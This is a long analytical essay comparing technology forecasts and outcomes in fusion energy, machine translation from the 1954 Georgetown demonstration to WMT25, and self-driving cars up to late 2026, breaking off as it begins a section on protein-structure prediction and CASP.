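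In August 2026, the company's article *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) said that SPARC would start operating "in coming months", beginning with low-power runs and working up to a gain above 1. The company argues that SPARC relies on well-tested tokamak physics, that the magnets were the main doubt, and that it has now tested 13 of the largest kind. It also says that SPARC can exceed a gain of 1 with or without the better state of confinement. These are the company's own claims, but together they make a fairly complete forecast, with a measure, a rough date and a reason. Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC's projected results under 2027, after a delay, and those of ITER, a much larger international tokamak, under 2039.

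If SPARC reaches a gain of 10, it will be the strongest result yet in magnetic fusion, but that gain is only about half of what Wurzel and Hsu think practical power needs. It would also provide little evidence about how long the materials last or whether a plant can make enough tritium.

Helion, a company in Washington state, made a bolder promise, originally saying that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity (more than the machine uses) as soon as 2024. In September, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the stated goal is now just to demonstrate electricity from fusion. Helion said that "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, although the industry commonly uses the term.

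Helion had also promised that its first power plant, Orion, would supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. Helion now says on its website that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase. A company executive said publicly that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. The 2024 forecast has failed, and the 2028 forecast is now so vague that Helion could meet it without selling any power.

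Two physicists published papers in 2026 questioning whether Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and he told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude". Helion's design also requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably would not. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy much more efficiently than past estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool.

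The formula for plant gain shows why so much depends on that efficiency. If a machine could recover 95% of its energy as electricity and return 90% of its own supply to the plasma, a Q of only 0.5 would be enough:

plant gain = 0.95 × 0.9 × (0.5 + 1) − 1 ≈ 0.28

Helion's approach is therefore possible in theory. The dispute is over whether a real machine can come close to such figures, and a public measurement of Polaris's electricity use and output would do much to settle it. Neuhauser notes that Helion generally shares much less about its research than its competitors do.

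Scientists outside the companies mostly expect a longer wait. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times that he is confident a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s, according to TechSpot. But he expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, expects substantial fusion power from experiments within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most, too short for commercial use. Holdren, who admits he has not followed the field closely since 2017, would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. ARC's promised date is more than fifteen years earlier than that.

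## Machine translation and the argument from a demonstration

The early case for machine translation rested on a machine that already worked, whereas fusion researchers had calculated a threshold long before any machine could cross it. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English a few seconds later. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, told the audience it was now "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible, according to IBM's press release. In the same speech, he predicted that translation in important fields might be a fact within three to five years. On the front page of the New York Times, Plumb (1954) reported in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that there were "no foreseeable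 limits" to the number of words the machine could store.

### Sixty sentences and six rules

The machine had a dictionary of 250 entries, some of which carried numerical codes, and six rules for acting on the codes. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". Its code made the computer look back for one of two other codes. *Nauka*, the word for science, carried the code for "of", so the computer translated *nauka o* as "science of". Another rule reversed the word order of *gyeneral mayor* to give "major general".

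The linguists had written the Russian sentences first and then worked out where to put the codes so that the computer would produce the right English. Many of the sentences were close copies of each other. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* lists 65 of the sentences, including "They prepare TNT out of coal", "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "Ammonite is prepared out of saltpeter". Reporters were impressed that the computer could tell whether the stem *ugl-* meant "angle" or "coal", but it could do this from the spelling alone, because the two Russian words, *ugla* and *uglya*, have different endings.

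Dostert acknowledged that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, but he told journalists that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used one rule for about every 42 words, so he was assuming that each rule would cover nearly five times as many words, even in text that nobody had chosen to suit the rules.

The demonstration, which he called "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", was closer to Langley's unmanned model of 1896. Both worked in conditions their makers had chosen and left out the hardest part of the problem.

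### Why ambiguity outgrew the dictionary

That part was ambiguity. Enlarging a dictionary adds new words, but it also adds meanings to words already in it, and each added meaning multiplies the number of ways to translate a sentence. If three words in a sentence have two possible translations each, there are 2³ = 8 ways to translate it. If a larger dictionary gives nine more of the words a second translation, there are 2¹² = 4,096. Four times as many ambiguous words produce 512 times as many possible translations.

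Partial success at reducing the choices could therefore look better than it was. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who in 1951 became the first person appointed to study machine translation, worked through a typical twenty-word Russian sentence from a scientific article. By his estimate it had a few tens of thousands of possible English versions. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four:

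3⁴ = 81 versions

A fifth of the words are still undecided after the reduction from tens of thousands to 81, even though that reduction looks like most of the job. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, called this impression the "80% fallacy", because the remaining fifth would take many times the effort of the rest. He thought the methods of the day left at least five or six words undecided in such a sentence.

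Dostert's answer to ambiguity was to start with a separate dictionary for each technical field, where words have narrower meanings. This helps, but a decade later, in an article on space biology, a US Air Force system still translated a Russian phrase about cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". The Russian word for "cell" also means "cage", and the word for "tissue" also means "fabric".

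### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's best-known example is much simpler than a scientific article. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" means either a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. English speakers know at once that the box was in a playpen, but he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

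The usual reply was that the program should look at more of the surrounding text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, argued that a reader who sees enough words on either side can always settle what a word means. Bar-Hillel agreed, but only for intelligent readers. John's story doesn't give any sizes, so the reader must already know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. A computer with the whole book in its memory would still lack that knowledge. Macklovitch (1995) adds that the reader must also reason that a thing has to be smaller than whatever contains it.

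Colleagues then asked why someone couldn't give the machine that knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing each one. He conceded that a machine might one day make the same inferences, but said that no one had seriously proposed how.

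With that concession, the argument rules out much less than he claimed. It works against a machine that has to look up every fact in a list, but not against one that infers facts or learns them from examples.

Bar-Hillel (1953) had been more careful, writing that fully automatic, accurate translation was out of the question in the near future and would take trillions of bits of storage, programs that could learn, or some combination of the two. By 1960 he was claiming something close to a proof that it was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Yet in the same survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) wrote that he did not believe machines unable to learn would ever translate consistently well, which seems to allow that machines able to learn might. Bar-Hillel (1962) rejected that possibility in *The Future of Machine Translation*,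 describing talk of learning machines as premature at best and saying that machine translation even of scientific text "will never approach" the quality of a qualified human's.

### The committee's verdict

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the American agencies funding the research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no one had yet produced machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that no one was likely to do so soon. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown's project had tried to produce useful translations but had to hire people to correct them. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

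The committee had a study in which people read physics papers translated by either a human or the Air Force's machine. Those who read the raw machine version were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Human correction narrowed the gaps to 11% and 13%. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translation, while outside contractors charged $33 for human translation.

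Bar-Hillel had already explained why machine translation could waste more time than it saved, even if the output were free. A translator might need two hours for a page. If a hundred scientists each need six extra minutes to read the machine's version, they lose ten hours in total to save the translator two.

ALPAC printed recent output from four systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this was unfair, because the 1954 system was built only for its own sentences while the later ones were given unprepared text. He is right that the comparison was a poor way to judge ten years of research, but it does show how little the demonstration had revealed about translating ordinary text. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, drew the same lesson, writing that small-scale experiments with language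 had proved "seriously deceptive".

The committee put government spending over the previous decade at about $20 million, though Hutchins thinks only $12 or $13 million of it went on American research into machine translation. He says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. Some projects had closed by then, and Georgetown's had received no money since 1963. Hutchins (2014) notes that research continued in Canada, France and Germany. By the late 1970s a Canadian system was translating weather bulletins, which use a small and repetitive vocabulary.

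The cuts probably did little to cause the long delay in machine translation, though fusion researchers blame cuts for the delay in their own field. The methods that eventually worked needed large collections of translated text in electronic form and far more computing power than anyone had in 1966. More money for hand-written rules would probably not have brought those methods much closer.

### From rules to statistics

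Around 1990 a group at IBM gave up on writing rules. Peter Brown and colleagues, in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), described a program that learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. Given a French sentence f, the program searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f given e)

The first term is the probability that someone would write e in English, and it favours fluent sentences. The second is the probability of f as a translation of e, and it favours accurate translations. The program estimated both from the parliamentary text, without any grammar programmed in.

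In an early test with a small vocabulary, just under half of 73 sentences came out acceptably. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (1994) reports that in a US government comparison in 1993, IBM's program scored higher than the established rule-based system, Systran, on fluency but lower on accuracy. So there was no leap in quality, but developers could now improve a system by giving it more text. That looks like a change in growth rate, though nobody has a single series of scores covering both periods that could confirm it.

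In 1960, Bar-Hillel warned researchers against expecting much from statistics. He also thought it dangerous to let a machine choose the most frequent translation of a word, because the result would read smoothly, making its mistakes hard to notice. He underestimated statistical methods, but he was right about the danger, which grew as the output became more fluent.

### Google's neural system and the claim of parity

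In 2016 Google replaced its statistical system with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of internal numbers and that processes the whole sentence at once instead of assembling it from phrases. Yonghui Wu and colleagues, in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), reported that it cut errors by 60% on average. They didn't get this figure by counting mistakes. Raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the 60% is the share of the distance between the old system and human translators that the new system covered. For Chinese to English, the old system scored 3.69, the new one 4.26 and the humans 4.64:

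(4.26 − 3.69) ÷ (4.64 − 3.69) = 0.60

The test used isolated, fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. It is equally accurate to say that the score rose by about half a point on a six-point scale.

Google Translate's switch to a neural system is the best candidate for a leap in the history of machine translation. Barak Turovsky, who managed the product, wrote that it had improved more in one step than in the previous ten years combined. If literally true, that puts the new system roughly nine or ten years ahead of the old trend, close to the minimum that AI Impacts would record. But Google published no yearly scores to check the claim against. Neural systems from universities had also been winning parts of the field's annual contest since 2015, so researchers saw the improvement arrive over a few years, even though users got it in a single update.

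Two years later, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that raters judging one sentence at a time found no significant difference between the company's system and professional translators. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators judge the same translations. The translators showed no significant preference on accuracy when they saw single sentences, but when they saw whole articles, they preferred the human version 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. Someone reading one sentence at a time can't notice that a name changes spelling between paragraphs or that a pronoun refers to the wrong person.

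*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Antonio Toral and colleagues, identified another flaw in Microsoft's test. About half of the Chinese sentences had themselves been translated from English, which made them easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translators were still ahead. Microsoft's measurement was honest and its system was very good, but the choice of sentences made the system look better than it was, as in the 1954 demonstration.

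### The contest in 2025

The annual contest, known as WMT, has since adopted both corrections. Its organisers now use whole documents originally written in the source language, and choose recent texts that the systems are unlikely to have seen. By 2024 the strongest entrants included large language models, which learn from huge amounts of general text rather than only from translations. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

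A year later, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, using professional annotators for the main results. The human translation was in the top group for only six of fifteen language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was the best system overall and led in fourteen pairs. This is far stronger evidence than Microsoft had in 2018, although each human reference shows only what particular translators produced for the contest, not the best a human could do.

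The organisers also found that the leading systems still struggled with specialist terms, unusual input and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Transcribed speech was the hardest material, probably because of errors in the transcripts, and literary text was the easiest. Time's *Translation Trouble* once reported that Bar-Hillel had given up all hope of acceptable machine translation of real literature. The contest doesn't quite refute him, because its English literary text was an amateur story from a fan fiction site.

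The contest's results can't show whether language models brought a leap, because the organisers keep making the test harder. In 2025 they used a program to estimate each text's difficulty and kept the hardest texts from three of the subject areas. For the next contest, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced pairs with small languages such as Ladin and Northern Sámi, and extra instructions on how to translate each text. Scores from different years therefore measure different things. Automatic scoring can't replace human judging, since the system it ranked first for all but one language pair in 2025 did considerably worse with human judges.

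### How Bar-Hillel did

Bar-Hillel was right that choosing a word's correct meaning often takes knowledge that isn't in the text. Systems without that knowledge kept making the mistakes he described.

His forecast for the methods of his time was also right, and unusually easy to check. In 1960 he offered to find printed Russian sentences that would defeat any fully automatic program its makers put forward in the near future. The output ALPAC collected a few years later suggests he would have had no trouble finding them. Dostert's forecast for the same period failed. Free online translation for the general public arrived in late 1997 with the website Babel Fish, about forty years after the dates he gave, and it was still often poor.

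The claim of permanent impossibility was wrong. Like Newcomb, Bar-Hillel went from the failure of every method he knew to the failure of every method there could be. His statement of 1953 has aged much better. A language model with 70 billion internal numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

70 billion × 16 ≈ 1.1 trillion bits

and it fills that space by learning. Bar-Hillel had named both conditions before Dostert's demonstration took place.

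Learned models seem to supply much of the knowledge Bar-Hillel thought a machine would lack. In 2017 Jakob Uszkoreit of Google described a test using the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired" and a second version ending in "too wide". French needs a different pronoun for "it" in each version, so a translator has to know that animals get tired and streets are wide. The transformer, then Google's newest type of network, translated both correctly, while the version of Google Translate in use at the time did not. This was again a demonstration on chosen sentences. Testing a current model on the box in the pen would prove even less, because the example is so famous that the model's training data almost certainly includes discussions of it.

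The contest results are better evidence, because a system that regularly translated sentences as if toy boxes could fit inside writing pens would not outrank professional translators on whole documents it had never seen. Nobody had to write the encyclopedia, because people had already written enough about boxes, pens and streets, mostly incidentally, for a program to learn the relevant facts from ordinary text. The remaining errors suggest that the program's knowledge is patchier than a human's, especially where there is less text to learn from.

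### Translators at work

Machine translation appears to have slowed the growth of translation jobs without eliminating the profession, even if machines can match many professional translations. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared American local labour markets with different levels of Google Translate use. Where use rose by one percentage point more, growth in translators' employment was about 0.7 points lower. They estimate that the United States would have added about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without Google Translate. That is a large effect for a small profession, but it consists of jobs that were never created, spread over more than a decade.

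Language models may be speeding this up. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of the translators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares could be lower.

Much of the work left for translators is correcting machine output. Bar-Hillel recommended this arrangement in 1960, when he urged researchers to stop pursuing full automation and pair machines with human editors. ALPAC found that correcting machine output cost more than translating by hand. It became cheaper once machine drafts were good enough that editors could leave most sentences alone, but clients who need a reliable contract or medical leaflet still pay someone to check the translation.

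## Self-driving cars and the argument from fast early progress

On 13 March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, with a $1 million prize. Fifteen vehicles started, and none got further than about seven miles. DARPA held the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles. Five of the 23 starters finished, and 22 went further than the best vehicle of 2004. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

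The record distance had grown about 18-fold in 19 months. At that rate, a car would have been able to drive 92 million miles between failures by early 2013, about as far as Americans drive for each road death. People could expect products within a few years without extrapolating that far, and many in the industry did.

### The left turn

The races also undermined an argument by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Their book *The New Division of Labor* (2004) argued that computers are good at work that follows rules someone can write down and bad at work that depends on recognising patterns, such as driving. A truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in so much at once, they wrote, that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" he follows.

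Stanley's software learned some of the rules itself, so its programmers didn't have to discover them all. Laser scanners measured the ground just ahead of the car, and a program learned what the flat parts looked like to a camera, which let it find flat ground further away. Levy and Murnane had assumed that people would have to write the knowledge down, much as Bar-Hillel had assumed about translation.

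But the desert race had no oncoming traffic, so no vehicle had to turn left across it. DARPA also gave each team a file of closely spaced GPS coordinates marking the route two hours before the start. Better evidence against the economists' view came in 2007, when six vehicles finished a DARPA race among other moving cars on the streets of a disused air base. In 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

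So Levy and Murnane were wrong about what computers could learn to do. But they gave no date, and their book was good guidance about truck drivers' jobs for the next fifteen years. The public couldn't ride in a car with nobody at the wheel until October 2020, when Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service in the suburbs of Phoenix.

### Forecasts from 2012 to 2026

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) lists twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he reports that none of those came true on time. He presents the list as evidence of hype, so it may lean towards bold forecasts. More recently, Waymo planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

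| Forecaster and date | Forecast, with any condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Within five years, "ordinary people can experience this" | Partly right: Waymo invited members of the public in April 2017, with staff at the wheel |
| Nissan, August 2013 | "Commercially-viable Autonomous Drive" in several models by 2020 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Wrong |
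| Steven Shladover, University of California, 2016 | No car that can drive itself in every situation until about 2075 | Open |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "fully autonomous" car "in commercial operation in 2021", for ride-hailing only | Wrong |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars to provide "the majority of Lyft rides within five years" | Wrong |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis "at scale" in dense cities in 2019 | Wrong: its company Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
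| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "Very confident" of Tesla robotaxis in 2020, where regulators allowed them | Wrong: service began in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Elon Musk, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Wrong: a month later he spoke of doubling a fleet of 30 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | More than 20 additional cities in 2026 | Nine more by the end of October |

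Whether Brin's forecast came true depends on its wording. He said only that people would experience the technology, and a ride with a safety driver arguably counts. If he had predicted a car with no driver, his date would have been about three years too early.

### Brooks's own record

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Almost all of those about cars give an earliest date, so an event that comes late, or never, counts in his favour. Some of the predictions are easy wins, such as no motorway lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. These are the more informative ones:

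| Prediction | Earliest date | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis between fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020 | A narrow miss, unless suburbs don't count |
| Driverless package delivery in a small part of a major US city | 2023 | The company Nuro began delivering pizzas in part of Houston in 2021 | A miss, if a pizza is a package |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Did not happen by then | Hit |
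| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025 | Hit so far |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in October 2026 | Open, probably a hit |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024 | Miss by eight years |

Brooks judges his forecast about electric cars more harshly than his forecast about driverless taxis. He calls the first "way too optimistic", although he said only that electric cars would not reach 30% before 2027. On taxis, he concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had expected no earlier than 2032, but objects that remote staff help the cars and that the cars can't stop quite everywhere. He had defined the service as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis do, and said nothing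 about remote help. Sceptics shouldn't redefine "driverless" after the fact any more than carmakers should, so his taxi forecast was a miss.

He made another in the 2026 scorecard, where he wrote that Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment" and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never came. The Cybercab began carrying paying passengers in Austin eight months later. He also thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten US cities during 2026, and it passed that number by September.

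Even with these misses, he did far better than the executives. He expected driverless taxis to spread slowly, city by city, and they have.

### Why the last 1% takes so long

A car that drives 99% of its miles without a mistake can still be far from finished. It makes a mistake every 100 miles, or 135 a year for someone who drives 13,500 miles, a typical American distance. Going from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point, but it makes mistakes 10,000 times rarer. The car would then make one mistake every million miles, or about one in 74 years of such driving.

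Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving team, calls this work a "march of nines", in which each extra nine takes about as much effort as the one before. If he is right, a car at 99% has taken two of the six steps to 99.9999%. The later steps may also be slower to measure, because a test fleet has to drive a million miles, on average, to see a one-in-a-million-miles problem once.

Deaths are much rarer still. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, published *Driving to Safety* in 2016. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers.

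The figure follows from a short calculation. Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with r deaths per mile. The chance that they drive n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−r × n)

If that chance is only 5%, a clean record over n miles is good evidence that the true rate is below r. Setting the expression to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

r × n = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

Statisticians call this the rule of three: to rule out a rate of r, one needs 3 ÷ r trials with no failure. For road deaths,

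n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the car was not at fault. When RAND published the report, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to a statement by Paddock quoted in Fortune (2016).

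Less serious harm is easier to measure. Fortune reports 2.29 million injuries over 3 trillion miles driven on American roads in 2013, or about 0.76 injuries per million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its cars have a lower rate. It can therefore learn fairly soon whether its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, but may not know for years whether they kill fewer people.

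The desert races revealed none of this, because a vehicle could complete the 132-mile course with about two nines of reliability. Progress on public roads was slower than the races suggested. Google told California's vehicle regulator that its test drivers had to take over once every 1,244 miles in the period to late 2015, and Waymo reported once every 29,945 miles in 2020. That is a 24-fold improvement in about five years, compared with an 18-fold improvement in the 19 months between the races. In 2021 the distance fell to about 8,000 miles, as Waymo expanded its testing in San Francisco. The comparison is rough because each company had some freedom to decide which takeovers to report.

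### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Hong reports that it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and was giving over 400,000 a week by February 2026. By the end of October it was operating in 15 American cities.

Waymo's service differs greatly between cities, which a count of cities doesn't show. In Dallas, Waymo began in February 2026 with people from a waiting list and opened to everyone in August, according to its *From the road* (2026). It had not yet tested on the city's freeways without a driver. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and about 50 in Houston, according to Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). Bloomberg's estimates for the individual cities add up to at least 3,600 cars, roughly twice the estimate that Brooks quotes for August 2025.

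The most detailed public figures come from California's utilities regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter. Hubbard suspects this was partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

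Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, so the figure can't be compared with ordinary crash statistics. In a fairer comparison, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues found that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo. The number of serious crashes was small, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

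It is less certain that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. At RAND's rate, human drivers would be involved in about two deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, their mileage would fall short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires.

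Tesla started later and is growing faster. It claimed 380,000 miles without a supervisor in the car by 22 July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and six weeks later it claimed a million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that it didn't say whether these include supervised miles.

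The size of Tesla's fleet is also unclear. The federal road safety regulator put it at about 1,000 vehicles, but Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that this figure includes registered cars that are not in service. The regulator had taken three actions over Tesla's driverless cars in about five weeks, including one over how the company certified the Cybercab. The Cybercab had eight crashes in roughly its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for the Cybercab without separate mileage data for that model.

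China's services are about as large as Waymo's. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and a peak of 250,000 a week that October.

### Help from people elsewhere

All these services rely on staff who aren't in the car. A Waymo can request help from a person in a control centre, who looks through its cameras and tells it how to proceed but doesn't steer it. Brooks describes a Waymo that tried three times to get past a delivery truck outside his house before someone apparently told it to turn round. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

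In January 2026 Brooks wrote that such cars were believed to need remote advice every few miles. The California figures point to a much lower rate. Waymo recorded 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, about four per hundred rides, or one every 200 miles. That count may exclude requests that a car resolves without stopping, so the two figures could be measuring different things.

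Remote help can fail when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. At some of these, the cars sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions until Waymo suspended the service. The company then changed its software so the cars would cross more decisively in a power cut.

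### Growth since 2023

To a resident of Phoenix or San Francisco, driverless taxis may seem to have arrived suddenly, but the ride figures don't show a leap. Waymo reported about 700,000 rides in 2023 and a little over 4 million in 2024, before the 15 million of 2025. A straight line through the first two years rises by 3.3 million rides a year, which gives

Years ahead = (15 − 4) ÷ (4 − 0.7) − 1 ≈ 2.3

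That is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires. Rides grew almost sixfold in 2024 but less than fourfold in 2025, so growth in 2025 fell short of an exponential trend. By September 2026, yearly growth in California, Waymo's oldest large market after Phoenix, had fallen to 50%.

Waymo's ridership has also grown faster since 2023 than in the years before, when it carried few passengers. But any successful product's growth speeds up when it goes on sale, and high percentage growth is easier to achieve from a small starting number. The ride figures since 2023 are best described as steady expansion from a small base. Tesla's mileage has grown much faster in percentage terms, but at a stage when adding a few hundred cars could multiply it.

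### Why the forecasts failed

Most of the forecasts up to 2019 failed because the cars weren't capable enough. Musk made his 2019 promise conditional on regulatory approval, but Arizona let Waymo carry the public without drivers in 2020, the year he had named, so a Tesla that could drive itself would have had somewhere to operate. In 2025, Tesla's taxis in Austin still had an employee in the front seat. Nissan's cars couldn't drive themselves in 2020 either.

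Ford's forecast failed partly because of cost. When Ford shut down Argo AI, its self-driving venture, in 2022, its chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off". General Motors missed its 2019 date because Cruise's cars weren't ready, but Cruise later ran a driverless service in San Francisco. By then, the trust of regulators and the public mattered as much as how well the cars drove. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Brooks says the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors closed the taxi business in December 2024.

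Waymo's cars can clearly run a taxi service, but the company is short of its target for 2026 because deploying them in each new city takes vehicles, depots, testing and sometimes a permit. California approved a large expansion only in August. Cost may still limit how far the service spreads. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though the division includes other businesses and Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share.

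Brooks's biggest error was to assume that a taxi service would have to wait for cars that never needed help. Waymo's cars stop for help about every 200 miles, a success rate of about 99.5% per mile. That is enough for a taxi as long as the car detects when it is stuck and waits safely. It needs to be more reliable than that only in avoiding dangerous mistakes that it doesn't detect.

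## Protein folding and the argument from a general method on a shared test

A self-driving car company may need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to learn whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Researchers who predict protein shapes get feedback much faster, because a computer can compare a predicted shape with a measured one almost instantly.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids from DNA, but measuring the shape can take years of laboratory work. In his speech accepting the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Christian Anfinsen argued that the sequence should, in theory, fully determine the shape. If he was right, a computer might be able to predict the shape from the sequence. In November 2020, DeepMind's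 program AlphaFold 2 did so for about two-thirds of the proteins in a blind test, with accuracy that the organisers considered comparable to laboratory work.

### A blind test scored from 0 to 100

The test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, founded by John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis in 1994 and held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure, and send teams only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to reply, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shapes. Because the answers aren't public, nobody can tune a program to fit them. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, most CASP proteins are also harder to predict than the average recently measured protein.

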